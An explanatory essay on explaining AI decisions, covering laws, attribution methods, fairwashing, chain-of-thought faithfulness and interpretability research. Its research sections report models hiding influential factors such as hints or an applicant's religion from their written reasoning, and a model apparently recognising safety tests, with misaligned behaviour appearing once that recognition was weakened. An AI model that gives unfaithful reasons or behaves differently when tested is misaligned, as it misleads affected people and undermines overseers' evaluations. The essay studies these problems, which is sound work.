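Several states have begun to fill the gaps. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, although they do not have to explain the result. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that gave people the right to know the principal reasons for a refusal, correct wrong data and appeal to a human. In 2025 the legislature postponed it before any of these rights took effect.

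From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. People will be able to ask how the technology reached its output and how the business used it. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so Californians can expect the same arguments about human reviewers that Europeans have had over Article 22 of the GDPR.

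Minnesota's privacy law comes closest to requiring the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK. Since July 2025, it has let people question a significant decision based on automated profiling and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do in future. But Minnesota and California both exempt much of the data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, so their laws might not cover a screening report on a tenant in Louis's position.

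## How explanations of AI decisions are produced, and how accurate they are

A lender that must give reasons for refusing credit first has to find out what they were. If its model is a short formula, the lender can read the reasons off the calculation. For a large neural network, it usually needs a post-hoc method, which varies the inputs and records how the output changes. A language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. Any of these explanations must be accurate enough to meet the Court of Justice's standard, which is to explain the principles "actually applied".

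### One refusal, several true explanations

Suppose a lender uses this interpretable model, with a pass mark of 60:

Score = 40 + 4 × monthly income in €1,000s − 6 × missed payments + 3 × years at address

An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. She scores 40 + 12 − 6 + 6 = 52, so the lender refuses her. If she has the formula, she can check the sum herself. Many lenders use far more complicated models, hoping for greater accuracy, though researchers disagree about how much less accurate simple models are.

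A counterfactual explanation would describe what would have got her accepted. An income of €5,000 would have given her exactly 60 points, and five years at the address would have given her 61. Removing the missed payment alone would have given her only 58, so an explanation that changes one thing at a time would leave it out, even though it lowered her score by six points. She would also have passed with no missed payment and an income of €3,500. The lender can truthfully give her any of these answers, but each would lead her to do something different.

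When a model is too complicated to write down, software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error. It alters the applicant's data, runs each altered version through the model and keeps the smallest change that leads to acceptance. Someone has to decide what "smallest" means, because the model does not determine whether €2,000 a month is a bigger change than three years at an address.

Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, always measuring each input's contribution against a comparison. With this formula, the contribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value for that input and the value for the person she is compared with. In this example, the typical approved applicant earns more than average but has moved more recently.

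| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (€3,500, 0.5 missed payments, 5 years), who scores 66 | −2 | −3 | −9 | −14 |
| Typical approved applicant (€5,000, no missed payments, 3 years), who scores 69 | −8 | −6 | −3 | −17 |

The loan applicant's short time at her address hurt her most when she was compared with the average applicant. When she was compared with the typical approved applicant, her income hurt her most and her time at the address hurt her least. Both sets of figures are correct, so whoever chooses the comparison decides which factor the explanation emphasizes. American lenders already have a similar choice when they write adverse-action notices.

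The contributions are easy to separate here because the formula only adds and subtracts. Suppose the lender also deducts ten points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at the address. The applicant now scores 42, which is 27 points below the typical approved applicant, and it is unclear which of the two factors the extra ten points should be attributed to.

The usual answer is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. Start with the comparison applicant and switch the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Then do this in every possible order and average the results. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

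φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison's values. The factorial term is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i does.

The missed payment lowers the score by 6 points if it switches before the address and by 16 if it switches afterwards. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is −11. The address gets −8, the average of −3 and −13, and income keeps its −8. The three values add up to −27, the whole gap. The formula splits the ten-point penalty equally between the missed payment and the address, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the lender's model implies that the two are equally to blame.

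Three inputs can be switched in eight combinations, but 30 inputs have more than a billion, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample, most often with a tool called SHAP. Another popular tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. In their general-purpose forms, neither tool uses information about the model's internal workings.

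### Methods that disagree

The two comparisons in the table put the applicant's three factors in opposite orders. Researchers measure such differences with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. An early study of this "disagreement problem" compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the study found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

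The same paper argues that much of this disagreement doesn't indicate error, because the methods often calculate different quantities. It advises researchers to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same comparison before concluding that a method is unstable. This is sound advice for engineers, but a refused applicant usually receives a single list of reasons that doesn't mention the comparison used, and she can't tell that another method would have given her a different list.

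*GRANITE* (2026) shows with a small constructed example that correlated inputs cause further disagreement between methods, even in a model that only adds the inputs up. If people who have recently moved tend to earn less, one method might attribute part of the applicant's income shortfall to her address, while another treats the two separately.

The explanation of a decision can depend on the type of model as well as the explanation method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different feature attributions. Models of the same type mostly agreed on attributions, but agreement was much lower between types, such as between a linear formula and a model built from decision trees.

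Two banks could refuse credit to the same people for different reasons. One bank's model might rely on income and the other's on time at the address, with both happening to reject the same applicants. Each bank's explanation would accurately describe its own model, but a pay rise would help an applicant only at the first bank. A regulator that compared the banks' decisions would find them identical.

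Some explanations describe nothing that the model has learned. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in parts of its brain because the researchers had run so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results about AI. Feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks, whose weights are random. The paper recommends testing each explanation against an explicit alternative and stating how uncertain the explanation is. If a bank's chart of reasons would look much the same for an untrained network, it gives the applicant no evidence about why the bank's trained network refused her.

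### Explanations that hide discrimination

A lender can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. SHAP and LIME test a model with artificial applicants, many of whom have combinations of data that no real person would have. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected these artificial cases. The models discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever a case looked artificial, and they lost very little accuracy. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that both tools gave apparently fair explanations of the discriminatory models, including in tests on data about reoffending.

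*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with models that based every decision on one protected characteristic. SHAP and LIME ranked irrelevant decoy features as the most important. The paper also proposes a scoring method that rated the correct explanation above the false ones every time, so auditors may be able to detect this particular attack.

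In another method, which researchers named *fairwashing* in 2019, the lender explains its decisions with a simpler model that imitates the real one but looks fairer. Suppose the real model assesses 1,000 people and refuses 40 women because of their sex. The lender could build a substitute that approves those 40 women and copies every other decision. The substitute would match the real model in 96% of cases, so it would seem to explain it faithfully, but it would show none of the discrimination.

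An auditor could catch this one by checking men and women separately, because the substitute matches every decision about men but only 90% of those about women. Such a gap does not prove deceit, since a substitute built in good faith will also match decisions about some groups better than others. The survey cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the public can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

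Lenders who want to hide discrimination may not need any of this machinery, because they can simply choose a convenient counterfactual. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. A model refuses her a loan, and two of the changes that would lead it to accept her are these:

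| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €28,000 | €26,000 |
| Sex | Male | Female |
| Job | Temporary | Permanent |
| Age | 30 | 31 |
| Number of features changed | 2 | 3 |
| Distance from her real data | 1.044 | 1.025 |

Only Change A suggests that her sex affected the decision. A lender that chooses the change with the fewest altered features should report A. But it could look at both, send her B and tell an auditor that it always chooses the change with the shortest distance, using a standard measure that puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. B is the smaller change on that measure.

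Hinns and colleagues tested how well an outside auditor could detect such choices with different amounts of access. Even an auditor with access to the whole procedure often failed to detect them, because honest counterfactuals vary so much in quality that the selected ones do not stand out. They conclude it is better to limit the lender's freedom in advance by standardising the procedure and making its results reproducible. Registering audits before anyone knows the results applies the same remedy.

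An auditor who can run the model can test it more directly, without using explanations. She can change only the applicant's sex in 10,000 files and count how many decisions change. To catch indirect discrimination, such as a penalty for part-time work, she would still have to compare the results for men and women.

### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that leads up to the answer. A bank that used such a model to assess loan applications could give these steps to an applicant as an explanation, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the information in the question affects the answer through the written steps. A model can also get from the question to the answer without relying on those steps, in which case they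 are a rationalisation.

Researchers commonly test for shortcuts by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six types of hint, such as a user's suggested answer, in 41,832 runs.

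When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend partly on how cases are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too wide for the classification method to explain.

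The final answers users see may be less informative than the full reasoning. In a cruder analysis based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models systematically suppress it. The gap may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who receives only the final answer will usually not see the hint acknowledged.

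*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a less artificial test than planting hints in exam questions. The researchers asked seven language models to make decisions closer to those that people worry about, on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions. Another model suggested factors that might affect the decisions, and the researchers created pairs of applications that differed in only one of these factors. They flagged a factor if it significantly changed the decisions but the deciding model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

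Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 loan applications in versions that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the version it refused, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts in the version it approved.

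Each of those two explanations would have looked sensible by itself. A refused applicant would have read that her debts were too high for her income, checked the figures and found them correct. The effect of religion shows only when someone compares the two.

Several models also favoured female job candidates and candidates with names common among Black Americans, by roughly three to five percentage points, without giving gender or race as a reason. In many other cases, the models did cite the factor that influenced them. The researchers call any systematic effect a bias, fair or not, and some factors they found, such as fluency in English, could be legitimate for some jobs. The loan and university applications were synthetic, and newer models have replaced most of the seven tested.

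Written reasoning seems more reliable on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 papers that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper has to write down the intermediate steps, which show how she got the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues object that even necessary reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the result. A loan decision based on a page of facts takes little working out, so a model could probably make it without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

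Task difficulty may be becoming a weaker safeguard, because as models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

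### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers look for explanations in a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing a reply. For years the most ambitious of them hoped to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. A complete description would let someone check the model's whole calculation.

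Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer AI models nearly completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that this goal still felt "far out of reach", and turned to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. He reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce.

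In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that individual neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In an old image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this argument as a working hypothesis and thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

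*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also finds neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. When used to detect harmful text, individual neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither result explains a decision, because a researcher who knows that one neuron responds to missed payments and another to foreign names still has to work out how much each of them, and thousands of others, affected the decision to refuse one applicant.

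Even a partial understanding of a network can be enough to show that a reassuring test result is wrong. The DeepMind essay describes how Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised that they were tests. When researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

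Anthropic has since developed a way to translate activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that if the activation can be recovered from the description, the description must contain the important information.

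The method has revealed things that the models did not write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model had recognised the test, although its written reasoning never mentioned it. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1%. Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

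The descriptions can also be false. Some mention phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. These errors are easy to catch, but Anthropic acknowledges that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Its researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), states that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful.

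*How robust are natural language autoencoders* independently tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first stage of training uses Claude's guesses about what the model might be processing, so the experimenters trained one version on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones. The first version's reconstructions captured 70% of the variation in the activations, and the second's captured 68%, yet 99.3% of the second version's statements were false about the text the model was processing. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the description is true, perhaps because a few correct words, such as the last word of the text, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction.

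The experimenters used a small, dated model and less training data than Anthropic, and even their ordinary version was right only 7.6% of the time. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Its claims about the text's general theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a particular person or thing in the text and 24% for claims about a detail.

Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. A monitor that is often wrong about details can still be useful, because a person can investigate whatever it flags. But an explanation sent to someone who was refused a loan has to get the details right, because she needs to know whether the model counted someone else's missed payment as hers.

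## Arguments for making explainability mandatory

Explanations of opaque models are often unreliable, and supporters of *mandatory explainability* see this as a reason to legislate. They want the law to make organisations explain their important AI decisions, or use only systems whose decisions they can explain. Their five main arguments support different legal duties.

### Challenging a decision

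The most common argument starts from the right to challenge a decision. People who have that right must be able to use it effectively, which they cannot do without knowing the reasons for the decision, so whoever makes the decision must tell them the reasons. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, quote them as calling contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

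People need to know the reasoning behind a decision as well as the data it used, because they can accept every fact on file and still dispute the conclusion. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that data and performance figures do not help someone who objects to the reasoning. Suppose a lender's records correctly show that an applicant has had three employers in two years. If she knows that this counted against her, she can reply that the jobs were fixed-term and that each led to a better-paid one. Otherwise, she may send payslips to prove her income, which the lender never doubted.

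An AI system's decision may not need explaining if a person then decides the case afresh. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system scores every claim. The insurer automatically pays those that score highly enough, and an employee assesses the rest without AI. The employee can explain each refusal herself, and nobody has to explain the model because it only approves claims. Buijsman, who otherwise favours explainability, accepts this arrangement and concludes that an organisation must be able to explain its final decision, but not necessarily the AI system that contributed to it.

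One reply is that a fresh decision corrects a single case and leaves the fault in place. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* (2024) points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. But if a reviewer only replaces a refusal with an approval, nobody learns why the program refused, and it will go on refusing similar people who don't appeal. The organisation therefore has good reason to investigate, but it can often do so without explaining the model to the applicant. For example, if reviewers overturn 300 refusals and 200 of them involve fixed-term contracts, the organisation can see the pattern in the results.

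The argument from contestability is therefore strong when a model refuses an application and weaker when a person decides independently. Even when a model decides, the applicant needs more than an explanation. Dignum, Michael and colleagues stress in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that contesting a decision also requires somebody to assess it.

### Planning around the rules

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on people's ability to direct their own lives. She calls the interest at stake *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to put one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Her argument has three premises:

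- People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they cannot avoid it.
- Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than other information does.
- Organisations can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

She concludes that people have a right to explanations from such institutions, which can be private. The argument applies to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and one of her main examples is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom a court executes without telling him the charge.

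One objection to the second premise is that evidence of unfairness would serve just as well as an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs for which he was qualified. The employers used personality tests, and they all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. This tip was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint, although Behm never received an explanation.

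Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have complained. Suppose an employer tells an applicant only that it rejected her because of her credit score. She probably won't know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, or that the score may be a poor measure of it. She needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

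People have to plan before they know the outcome, so they need to know the general rules more than they need explanations of individual outcomes. For example, a woman considering a move would like to know now that her bank prefers customers with three years at the same address, rather than learn it from a refusal letter after she has moved. Vredenburgh asks organisations to explain their main rules, the reasons for them, and what people generally need to do to satisfy them. She thinks explanations tailored to every applicant would cost too much, and proposes instead that people have free access to experts who can help them apply the rules to their own case.

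Her own example of why experts are necessary also shows that general rules are not always enough. After Indiana began automating its welfare system, claimants received refusal notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Previously, according to a state senator, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. A claimant who knew the rule perfectly would still have needed that information. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) also argues from autonomy for a right to explanation when a decision could change someone's life.

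Individual explanations can also reduce people's autonomy. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as moving to a new home, giving up alcohol or having mental health treatment. The advice gives the parents more power to get what they want, but they have little choice except to follow it and cannot check whether it makes sense, so the agency gains power over their private lives. In Pamuk's words, "empowering subjection is still subjection." This is a serious objection to telling people only what they would have to change to get a different decision. It is weaker against Vredenburgh's proposal, because parents who know the rules and the reasons for them have a basis for objecting.

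Another objection concerns decisions that do not follow rules set in advance. A benefits office can state its criteria because legislators have written them down, but a company choosing a head of research may not know what it is looking for until it meets the candidates. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are true and people can check them, and that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go along. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness and trust can support one in particular cases.

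Vredenburgh already allows for some of this variation. When a system imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, she would accept rougher explanations. Her argument is therefore most convincing for welfare, punishment and other areas where the state has promised to follow rules.

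### Respect

Suppose a lender refuses loans to two people who could never have repaid them, and gives a reason to only one. Neither could have won an appeal, and neither intends to apply again, so a reason would have had no practical use. Many people would still think the lender had treated the applicant who got no reason badly.

According to the argument from respect, an organisation that imposes a serious decision on someone owes her reasons, even if they make no difference to the result. People can understand reasons and respond to them, and an organisation that gives none ignores this capacity and treats her as an object to process. Metikoš and van Domselaar link this view to theories of justice that value a fair procedure for its own sake. They quote Kaminski and Urban, who describe a right to contest as "a form of respect".

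Giving people a reason that software generated after the decision may show them no respect. In the loan experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal when a sentence about religion had changed the decision. A bank that sent her that explanation would be inviting her to argue about her debts, which had not decided the outcome.

Metikoš and van Domselaar draw on work by Zerilli and colleagues to present a reply similar to the earlier comparison with an appeal court. The parties to a case argue about the reasons a judge has given, not the mood or upbringing behind them, and they could argue in the same way about a plausible approximation of a model's reasoning. On this view, the approximation must have some basis in how the model behaves, but it need not be fully faithful.

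The comparison leaves out that a judgment depends on the judge's reasons. If an appeal court finds the reasons unsound, it may overturn the verdict. A bank's explanation is comparable only if the bank would reconsider when the applicant proved the stated reason false. If the bank says that her debts are too high, she shows that they belong to someone else, and the bank still refuses without giving another reason, then the refusal does not depend on the reason it gave. This suggests that an organisation that produces a reason after making a decision must be willing to change the decision if the reason turns out to be wrong.

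Even sincere explanations can make a bad system look acceptable. Metikoš and van Domselaar give the example of a discriminatory profiling system that is explained as unbiased. The litigants could debate courteously while the system kept profiling them by ethnicity.

When a bank uses software to decide on applications, an applicant who asks for reasons is questioning the bank, whose managers chose the software, set the threshold and can explain those choices. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can get the explanations people want from automated systems. Taylor argues that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, which software is not, and in a passage quoted on downes.ca compares it to asking a cloud why it rained. The comparison would be fair if the applicant were questioning the software rather than the bank.

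### Errors that average accuracy hides

A model can be accurate on average because it relies on something irrelevant. People cannot detect this from the accuracy figure alone, but an explanation can show what the model relied on. Supporters conclude that the law should require explanations wherever relying on something irrelevant could do serious harm.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays and did very well on images from the collections used to train them. The researchers used feature attribution to map which parts of each image most affected the result. The maps often highlighted the letters that radiographers place near the edge of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters looked different in the collections for Covid-19 patients and other patients, so a network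 could tell the two groups apart without using the image of the lungs.

The same researchers also tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, and performance fell sharply. That test revealed the problem without any explanation, although it didn't identify the cause. Some errors are even easier to notice, such as Buijsman's example of Tesla driving software that mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway.

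An older medical case is better evidence that tests can miss an error. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same records had learned a readable rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The records showed this pattern because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent those patients home.

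More tests on similar records would have confirmed the rule, because it accurately described what had happened to patients under existing care. Only someone who could read the rule and understood medicine would see the danger. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because they could not see whether it had learned the same pattern or others like it.

A readable model exposed the error in that case, but post-hoc explanations may not do as well. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of post-hoc method on models trained to rely on misleading cues. The methods were ineffective when users did not already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some methods also wrongly indicated that a model relied on a misleading cue. Error detection is therefore a stronger argument for interpretable models and expert examination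 than for sending everyone a post-hoc explanation.

In *No right to an explanation*, philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to justify a general right. Their argument is persuasive against an individual right, since a pneumonia patient sent home would have had no reason to suspect the rule about asthma. It is less persuasive against requiring developers to examine their models before use, because one hidden rule can endanger every patient it applies to.

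Buijsman adds that even an accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions, because people have to notice when it is wrong. He cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was right 75% of the time. In another experiment he describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after it became less accurate.

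According to Buijsman, explanations did poorly in most other experiments because the methods failed to make people understand the systems. If he is right, better explanations could still work. In the meantime, a law requiring explanations for human supervisors would mostly produce the kinds that have failed.

### Giving firms a reason to build explainable systems

A lender can give accurate reasons for refusing a loan only if developers have built its system to supply them. Supporters argue that companies voluntarily disclose too little, as the low average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests. Building an explainable system takes effort, and the people who would benefit most are often refused applicants, who bring in no revenue. Supporters conclude that only a legal duty will make explainability matter to companies when they design or buy systems.

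BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents more than 40 national consumer groups and campaigned for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) supports mandatory explainability, arguing that scrutiny discourages companies from using discriminatory or unfair criteria that would otherwise stay hidden. It also argues that consumers need explanations to contest decisions, because those who don't know why a company refused them can't recognise a breach of their rights.

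BEUC asks the EU to issue guidelines that would make Article 86 more demanding in practice:

- Companies should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.
- A company that thinks it owes no explanation should have to justify its refusal within a short, fixed time.
- A consumer whose explanation suggests a breach should be able to take it to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act.

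BEUC wants consumers to be able to tell from a single explanation whether a company used biased data, failed to validate its system or lacked effective human oversight. A letter that accurately gives "your income was too low" as the reason would reveal none of these. To meet BEUC's aims, the letter would also have to describe the system and how the company supervises it.

BEUC offers no data showing that explanation duties have deterred unfair design, and evidence from the United States is mixed. The best example in favour is NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring that the credit bureau Equifax launched in 2018. Its engineers restricted the network so that, for instance, an extra missed payment could never raise a score. This allowed American lenders to extract the specific reasons they must give to refused applicants. The duty seems to have influenced the design, because an unrestricted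 network would have been harder to sell to lenders.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits and notify applicants. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their tools, so some may have had nothing to publish. But because outsiders cannot tell which employers are breaking the law, employers have little reason to change what they do.

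A legal duty can also weaken without a change in the statute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance that lenders cannot use a model's complexity to excuse vague reasons. Lenders still have the underlying duty, but they now have less reason to expect the Bureau to enforce it.

The number of decisions a company must explain may matter as much as how strict the duty is. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) notes that very few people have ever used their right to see the data organisations hold on them, and predicts that even fewer will ask for explanations. Suppose a lender refuses 50,000 people a year and one in 500 asks why. One employee can write the 100 letters required without any change to the model. If the lender has to give reasons to all 50,000, it needs a system that produces them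 routinely. This favours BEUC's proposal for automatic explanations, and may help explain why American credit law influenced the design of models.

### Who should receive the explanation

The five arguments support duties to different people.

| Argument | Who should receive the information | What they should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Contestability | The person refused | The reasons for the final decision, in time to challenge it |
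| Autonomy | The public, before anyone applies | The main rules, the case for them and how people can usually satisfy them |
| Respect | The person refused | A reason that the organisation would reconsider if it proved false |
| Error detection | Regulators and independent experts | Access to the model, its data and its test results |
| Incentives | Everyone refused, with a regulator checking | Specific reasons, without having to ask |

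*Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2022) finds a similar division in the GDPR between general explanations for authorities and auditors and individual explanations for the people affected. Mostowy bases individual explanations on the right to contest a decision, as the Court of Justice later did in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Colorado's legislators also chose a duty to explain individual decisions when they re-enacted the state's postponed AI law in May 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

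Explanations to individuals are a poor way to find errors like the one about asthma, because each patient sees only her own case. They also do not give voters a justification of the whole system. But giving a regulator access to a system does not let a refused borrower see that the bank has counted someone else's debt as hers.

A duty to explain individual decisions restricts the choice of model more than a duty to have the model tested. A regulator can test an opaque model on thousands of cases and approve it without being able to explain any single output. But an organisation that must give people a true and specific reason for refusing them cannot use such a model to decide whom to refuse.

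## Arguments against mandatory explainability, and the alternatives proposed

If the law forbids decisions that nobody can explain, organisations will have to give up some models, possibly including the most accurate ones. The OECD acknowledges this in its commentary on Principle 1.3. To make a system explainable, developers may have to cut its variables to a set small enough for people to understand, which could work less well for a complex problem. Explainability may also weaken privacy and security, and its cost may disproportionately disadvantage small companies. Critics also object that human decision-makers cannot fully explain themselves either, and that explanations can reassure people who should be worried.

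### Accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that where doctors do not understand the causes of a disease, a model's accuracy matters more than an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Patients were right to take both because the drugs worked. Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

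London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. The pattern was real, so a hospital could have used such a model to find other patients who needed more than standard care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could go home, because its data could not show this. London is right, but the researchers noticed the limits of the data because they could read the rule.

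Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that organisations usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for structured data, such as tables of people's ages, incomes and previous arrests. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis using more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced an alternative model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the three-rule model had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

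A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

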